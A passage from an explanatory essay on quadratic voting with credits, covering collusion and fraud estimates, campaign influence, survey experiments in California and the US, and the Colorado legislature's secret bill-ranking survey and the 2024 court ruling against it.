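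Such a small group has trouble holding together, because each member has to buy more votes than she would on her own and can save money by quietly buying fewer. Weyl finds that this temptation is strongest when the two sides are evenly matched. In a lopsided contest, once one of two conspirators has bought half the votes they need, the other may well gain by buying the rest. Even so, allowing for defection raises his estimate to nearly 100 people.

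The public can also make an election harder to steal, because people who know that conspiracies are likely will expect a closer result and buy more votes. Weyl estimates that the 100 strongest opponents of gay marriage, by conspiring, would raise the inefficiency of a Californian vote from 0.058 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, where zero means that the better side always wins. It would take roughly a thousand conspirators to do serious damage, and he thinks the authorities would probably notice a group of that size.

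Weyl offers these results as approximations, not full proofs, and says he is at least 90 per cent confident in his main claims. The results also depend on a few people having extremely strong preferences. If there is a limit to how much anyone cares, the temptation to defect no longer forces conspiracies to be larger, although the public's reaction is an even stronger protection.

Georgescu and colleagues repeat Weyl's conclusion when they discuss collusion under fixed budgets, but they do not derive a version for credits, which would look quite different. Seven people with 100 credits each can cast at most 70 votes on an issue, so a tiny conspiracy is harmless in a large electorate. Conspirators would still be tempted to defect, because each could use her credits on her own cause instead of the group's. But the public would find it harder to react, because voters could answer a bloc on one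 issue only by giving up votes on others. Under quadratic voting with money, ordinary voters spend so little that they can easily spend more.

Fraud under false names also works differently with credits than with money. With money, false names let a person split a large purchase into smaller ones that cost less in total. Weyl estimates that one or two dozen names could cause harm in California if nobody suspected fraud, but that it would take hundreds of thousands if people did. With credits, each false name brings a new budget. A dozen names could cast 120 votes on an issue where an honest voter can cast ten, the same advantage they would give under one person, one vote.

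### Paying for persuasion

Some economists argue that quadratic voting with money would have much the same effect as collusion, even without bribery. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, rich supporters would at some point switch from buying votes to funding advertising, all at the same number of votes, however much they had to spend. The campaign would use the rest of their money to win votes from people who cared less. Conspirators would also spend equal amounts on votes, because that is the cheapest way to buy a given total.

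Under one person, one vote, campaign money can change which side a person supports or get her to the polls. When people vote with credits, it can also change how many credits she spends on an issue.

Suppose a voter cares equally about ten issues, and a campaign convinces her that a vote on one of them is twice as likely to decide the result as a vote on any of the others. Her best number of votes on that issue rises from about 3.2 to 5.5. The campaign has gained about 75 per cent more votes from her by changing only her estimate of the odds. Quadratic voting with money is even more sensitive to such beliefs. If a project's opponents think their votes are twice as likely to matter as its supporters think theirs are, the opponents buy twice as many votes for every dollar at stake and can defeat the project even if its benefits are nearly double its costs.

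Campaigns already exaggerate how close a race is in order to raise turnout, and the other side can do the same. Groups with more money, or with members who trust what the group tells them, have the advantage. Voting with credits makes that advantage more valuable because these groups can also influence how voters spend their credits.

### Turnout and movements

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, question whether people would buy votes as the theory predicts. In theory, someone with $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025. They give the example of a citizen who drives to the polls out of civic duty and then spends that amount. They think many people would instead spend a dollar on one vote, and that if even a quarter of voters did so, their votes would far outnumber those of everyone who followed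 the theory. Credits largely avoid this problem because they have no other use, so voters may as well spend their whole budget.

Credits do not correct uneven turnout. If 60 per cent of homeowners vote and 40 per cent of tenants do, a homeowner has on average one and a half times as much weight as a tenant under one person, one vote, and the same is true with equal credit budgets. The complexity of the ballot may also change who votes. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a voter complaining that the instructions are "a math test", but do not claim to know which groups would abstain. They stress that low turnout biases the result only if some kinds of voter abstain more than others.

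In one standard model, people vote only if the benefit they expect outweighs the trouble. Kaplow and Kominers show that quadratic voting with money would then give strong feelings far too much weight. People who care twice as much are four times as likely to turn out and cast twice as many votes each, so as a group they have eight times the weight. With credits they have only twice the weight, as they would under one person, one vote. The benefit a voter expects from a fixed budget of credits rises in proportion to her stakes, so people who care twice as much are twice as likely to turn out, but each casts the same ballot as anyone else with the same priorities. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that the model describes real elections, since it predicts that hardly anyone will vote in a large one.

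They are more worried about what they call affinity groups, such as churches, parties and environmental organisations. A religious leader might tell followers to spend at least as much on the right candidate as they put on the collection plate. A follower who spends $10 casts about 3.2 votes, while someone who spends $1 casts one. Under one person, one vote, the leader can persuade people to vote and tell them which side to support, but cannot make their votes count for more.

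The same thing could happen with credits. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members who would otherwise spread their credits evenly over ten issues, giving each issue about 31,600 votes. If its leaders recommend putting 49 credits on one issue and dividing the rest evenly, that issue gets 70,000 votes and each of the others about 23,800. This may be fair if the members do care most about that issue. A persistent minority needs this kind of coordination to win anything with credits, and a poor community with a strong church may be better at it than a rich suburb. But people who care just as much and have no organisation, such as tenants scattered across a city, would get less from the same budget.

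Weyl's argument about defection is weak against such movements. Kaplow and Kominers reply that a follower whose religious leader asks for $10 is unlikely to cheat in the voting booth, because going against the group is psychologically and socially difficult. They add that larger countries tend to have more and bigger groups, so a large electorate does not dilute their influence. They also expect other voters to buy fewer votes, not more, if they think a bloc is sure to win. These points are about money, but the one about loyalty applies equally to credits. Voters who gave up on one issue would have more credits left for other issues, so a bloc that won easily on one issue would face more opposition on others.

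Long ballots give organised groups another advantage. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that voters would budget across the whole ballot even if they were paying in money, and might spend nothing on a proposal that seemed too extreme to pass. Credits give voters a fixed budget, and opponents may save their credits, as Jeffers expects voters without a stake to do. If 5,000 members of a movement each put all 100 credits on such a measure, they win unless more than 50,000 of the 95,000 opponents spend a credit each. With one free vote per issue, they would win only if fewer than 5,000 opponents voted.

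## What voters and legislators have done with credits

People who argue about voting with credits usually assume that voters will divide their credits roughly as the theory predicts. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption in surveys, and Democrats in the Colorado legislature used credits for several years to choose which bills should get money. Neither the surveys nor the legislators' votes were binding public elections.

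### Four propositions in California

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They asked how each person would vote on four propositions that might appear on the November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual classes in public schools, a requirement that police report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, a longer wait before teachers get tenure, and public votes on very large building projects.

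Participants first voted on all four propositions in the ordinary way, then divided 100 points among them to show how much each one mattered. Casella and Sanchez next assigned people at random to one of two new ballots. After they removed incomplete and careless answers, 306 people had a bonus vote to add to one proposition, and 313 had a simplified form of credit quadratic voting. The quadratic group never saw any credits. They chose among four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or a single vote worth 2, and could cast only one on each proposition. The single vote's weight of 2 equals the number of votes that four credits give under the quadratic rule. To make the choices matter, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

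The new ballots gave the same result as majority rule on all four propositions. One election per ballot is little evidence, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates from each group by drawing respondents at random, allowing repeats. They scored each voting rule by the points people had assigned. A rule scores zero if it does no better than tossing a coin for each proposition, and 100 per cent if the side with more points always wins. When they counted the votes people actually cast, they got these results.

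| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 306 | 313 |
| Simulated elections in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 35% |
| Score under majority rule | 72% | 95% |
| Score under the new ballot | 80% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win that left voters worse off overall than majority rule | 28% | 36% |

Quadratic voting and the bonus vote both scored higher than majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. Majority rule left little room for improvement, especially in the quadratic group. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups and simulated how people would vote, minorities won something in 34 per cent of elections under quadratic voting and 18 per cent with the bonus vote. The average score was 97 per cent under quadratic voting, 94 per cent with the bonus vote and 89 per cent under majority rule. Both ballots also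 spread the benefits more evenly among voters.

Everyone had 100 points to assign, so the scoring could not reveal the errors caused by giving voters equal budgets when one has far more at stake than another.

A few choices can matter a great deal, as in the vote on the immigration proposition. In the bonus-vote group, 129 people opposed it and 125 supported it. Supporters gave it about 35 points each on average and opponents about 27, so the bonus vote should have helped the supporters. But opponents cast 52 bonus votes on it and supporters cast 45, and it failed by 181 to 170. Sixteen supporters who had rated it their top priority used their bonus vote elsewhere, as did seven such opponents. Casella and Sanchez warn that differences this small may be due to chance.

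By their scoring, the proposition should have passed in that group. But the scoring counts only respondents' feelings, and the undocumented immigrants whom the police would have reported could not vote in a real referendum. Jeffers worries about people who have no credits to defend themselves with, and here an intense minority would have won at the expense of such people.

### Skipping the less important questions

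Respondents concentrated their votes more than the theory recommends. Given the points they had assigned, 24 per cent of the quadratic group should have chosen the single heavy vote, but 40 per cent did. Only 9 per cent chose to vote on all four propositions.

The 313 people cast 1,116 votes when they had one free vote per proposition, but 607 on the quadratic ballot. The number voting on the building-projects proposition fell from 264 to 120. Jeffers predicted that credits would lead people to skip questions that mattered less to them, and in this experiment they often did.

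The simplified ballot exaggerates the effect because voters could not cast less than a full vote. Even if everyone had followed the theory exactly, they would have cast only about 720 votes. A voter with 100 credits can put one credit on a minor question and still have 99 for the others, so fewer people would need to skip it.

Casella and Sanchez also tested a remedy, adding an ordinary vote on every proposition to the weighted ones. Minorities then won something in 22 per cent of the simulated elections instead of 35. The share of those elections that left voters worse off than under majority rule fell from 36 per cent to 17, and the overall score rose slightly. This assumes that people would have used their weighted votes the same way if they had also had ordinary ones. If so, an ordinary vote on every question would meet part of Jeffers's objection with little loss.

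### Credits and ordinary rating scales

Surveys usually measure strength of feeling by asking whether people favour a policy a little, moderately or a great deal. People can give as many strong answers as they like, so on divisive subjects many choose the strongest one available. Quadratic voting gives them a limited number of credits to divide among the issues, so a stronger answer on one leaves fewer credits for the others. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten tested whether the answers it produces better predict what people do.

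In October 2018, researchers randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to one of three questionnaires about the same ten policies, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage. One group used an ordinary scale. Another used the scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, and the credits needed for each policy equaled the square of the number of votes cast on it.

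Respondents could then act on their opinions by promising part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group on either side of the gun or immigration debate. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered the questions again and could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

Credits were the best method overall for distinguishing people who acted on their opinions from people who did not. On gun control, the difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was roughly $20 greater with credits than with the ordinary scale. Credits also better predicted how much people would write about abortion, but they made almost no difference for the minimum wage. Answers given with credits were noisier, perhaps because 100 credits were too few for some people and too many for others.

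Voting with credits also revealed more self-interest. On the ordinary scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so the answers did little to distinguish those who would benefit. With credits, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. People who had just had a child or planned to have one also cast more votes for parental leave. Cavaillé and colleagues found the same pattern among gun owners on gun control and among people likely to gain from a higher minimum wage.

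Defenders of credits can cite this as evidence that the ballot measures what it should. It also supports Jeffers's prediction that credits give more weight to people with a personal stake. The survey does not show which group would make better decisions.

Neither experiment compared the quadratic price with a linear one, and Cavaillé and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. In theory, a linear price should make voters put everything on one issue. The Californians' choices suggest that many would, since they preferred a single heavy vote even when it halved their total voting weight. In the larger survey, which had ten issues and allowed finer choices, few people cast more than seven votes (49 credits) on any one policy.

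### Whether voters can make the trade-offs

Hasen doubts that voters can trade off unrelated questions rationally, and the Californian experiment gives him some support. Casella and Sanchez fitted a statistical model to the choices and found that about half of the quadratic group chose a number of votes that did not fit their stated priorities. If everyone had followed the theory, the figure would have been about 5 per cent. About four in five put their votes on the propositions they had rated most important, so people seem to have found it harder to decide how far to concentrate their votes than to choose propositions.

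Their mistakes did less damage than one might expect. The quadratic group scored 98 per cent with their actual votes and would have scored 99.6 per cent if they had followed the theory. With the bonus vote, the figures were 80 and 92 per cent. Casella and Sanchez also simulated people who supported their preferred side but chose at random how to spread their votes. On average, these people did as well as they would have under majority rule. Voters who use credits badly may therefore lose the benefits without doing worse than under majority rule, as long as the mistakes on each side cancel out, which they did not on the immigration proposition.

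Credits put some people off. In the American survey, 6 per cent of the people given credits dropped out, compared with 1 per cent of the others, though party and ideology did not predict who left. Cavaillé and colleagues note that an earlier survey by David Quarfoot and co-authors, *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), found no difference in dropout rates. Apart from a 90-second instruction video, answering with credits took about as long as answering the ordinary questions and rating each issue's importance.

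The conditions in these experiments were fairly easy. Mechanical Turk workers are used to online surveys, and Casella and Sanchez excluded anyone who failed an attention check. No campaign told respondents how to divide their votes, and none had to read a long ballot in a polling booth. Kaplow and Kominers expect real voters to rely on rules of thumb, which could lead many people to make the same mistake. Neither experiment set out to measure whether people thought credits were fair.

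The results make it hard to argue that the trade-offs are beyond voters' capacity, at least on short ballots with good instructions. But how well voters make trade-offs is not relevant to Hasen's other objection, that citizens should not have to make them at all.

### Ranking bills in Colorado

Every year, Colorado's legislature sets aside a small part of the state budget for new bills. In 2019 the amount was about $40 million, but more than 100 bills, with a total cost of over $120 million, needed funding. The Colorado Sun (2019) described how the Democrats, who controlled both chambers, tried to choose among them.

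The year before, Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative, had given each House Democrat 15 votes for 15 bills. Many bills got similar totals, and he called the result a "big blob". A mutual friend then put him in touch with Weyl, and in 2019 the House Democrats voted with credits. Hansen said that some of his colleagues "had to remind themselves what a square was", but a computer did most of the arithmetic. A bill on equal pay came first, and health bills took five of the top ten places.

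Hansen thought credits had given a clearer picture of what members wanted, but this is hard to check. Senate Democrats ranked their bills that year instead, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who ran the process, found ranking "more straightforward". The two chambers had different members, and House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House, so comparing their lists would not show which method worked better.

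Two of the session's most important proposals received few votes. One would legalise sports betting, and the other would ask voters to end taxpayer refunds permanently. Hansen believed that members had saved their credits because they correctly expected both to be funded anyway. If he was right, members understood the system well, but the totals partly reflected their guesses about which bills needed help.

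Every Democrat had the same budget of credits, but Republicans had none. According to Colorado Politics (2023), only members of the majority party could vote, and the survey usually covered only their bills. Colorado's experience therefore doesn't show whether credits protect a persistent minority, since the minority party could not vote.

Even with the survey, a bill still needed hearings and a recorded vote in each chamber, where every member had one vote. But a bill that got no money might never reach those votes. The public radio report *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (KUNC, 2024) describes a plan to buy cameras that detect wildfires. The plan failed in the House year after year, without a public vote, after ranking low in that chamber's survey. Bills near the top usually passed more often than those near the bottom, though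 popular bills might have passed without a survey. In 2023 the legislature created an "In God We Trust" licence plate even though the bill had ranked at the bottom.

### Secret ballots for representatives

The Democrats kept their individual ballots secret and, for several years, the results too. In 2023 they released a ranking of 140 bills without names, but party leaders still did not consider the results public records, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023). That July, a conservative group called the Public Trust Institute and a resident named David Fornof sued the legislature.

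Judge David Goldberg ruled for them in January 2024. His ruling, Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), describes how the system worked by then. RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl helped start, emailed legislators private links to a list of bills, added up their votes, sent back the totals and destroyed the individual ballots.

Goldberg found quadratic voting lawful in itself and called it a useful way for a busy legislature to set priorities, but he objected to the anonymity. Colorado's open meetings law bars public bodies from adopting a position by secret ballot, defined as a vote that hides from the public who voted or what position they took. The legislators argued that the survey was only a snapshot of opinion and that every bill still had to go through public debates and votes. Goldberg answered that the law protects the public's ability to observe the whole process, including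 how legislators choose which bills to advance. He also held that a series of private ballots could amount to a meeting, because members had used a contractor to exchange views they could not lawfully exchange in private.

The ruling barred the Democrats from using credits without full transparency. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that they could continue if they made their votes public.

Citizens and representatives need different rules on secrecy. A citizen does not have to account for her vote to anybody, so the secret ballot can protect her from threats and bribery. A representative votes on behalf of constituents, who need to know what she did to reward or remove her sensibly. Goldberg pointed out that a member's ranking might reveal deals with colleagues or conflict with what she had told her constituents.

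Hansen had defended anonymity because it let members say what they wanted without political pressure. He had a point, since a published ballot helps lobbyists check on a representative as much as it helps voters. But members face the same pressure over every recorded vote on a bill, and if those votes were secret, constituents couldn't judge their representatives.

Published credit ballots reveal more than published ordinary votes, but they are easier to misread. A vote for wildfire cameras shows that a member supports them, while her credits show how much influence on other bills she gave up for them. If she calls the cameras her top priority but spends no credits on them, she may have misled her constituents, or she may have thought the cameras were certain to be funded. Constituents can ask her about this only if they can see her ballot.

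### After the ruling

In 2024 the Democrats published their names but stopped using credits, though the ruling had not required them to stop. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024) reported that they would use a Google form to pick their top bills from about 320 competing for $25 million. Members chose favourites in three categories: tax credits, bills costing less than $200,000 and bills costing more. Most Democrats took part, though it was optional, and the published results included no Republicans. Goodland writes in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that the new process replaced quadratic voting. She describes quadratic voting as illegal under the ruling, but Goldberg had ruled only against the secret version.

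The Colorado General Assembly also changed the law it had broken. *Senate Bill 24-157* (2024), which the governor signed in March, exempts written messages between legislators from the open meetings law. It also counts a quorum at the legislature's meetings only if the members take part at the same time. The Act does not mention quadratic voting, but it weakens the part of Goldberg's reasoning that treated separate electronic ballots as a single meeting. Legislators could now argue that a credit ballot is a written message and that the ban on secret ballots no longer covers it. A court might reply that members who vote through a contractor are not exchanging messages with each other.

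Under the Act, the public can still request legislators' messages through the state's open records law. That would not have helped anyone who wanted to see the credit ballots, because RadicalxChange had deleted them. Requests can also be expensive. Roberts (2026), in *2024 open meetings law exemptions a barrier to transparency*, reports that a taxpayer advocate told a public hearing on December 1, 2026 that a request for three legislators' messages would now cost more than $1,500. The exemptions were still in force. Earlier that year, a group of organisations had proposed a right-to-know amendment to the state constitution, but it failed because the board that reviews ballot measures found it did not meet the state's single-subject rule.
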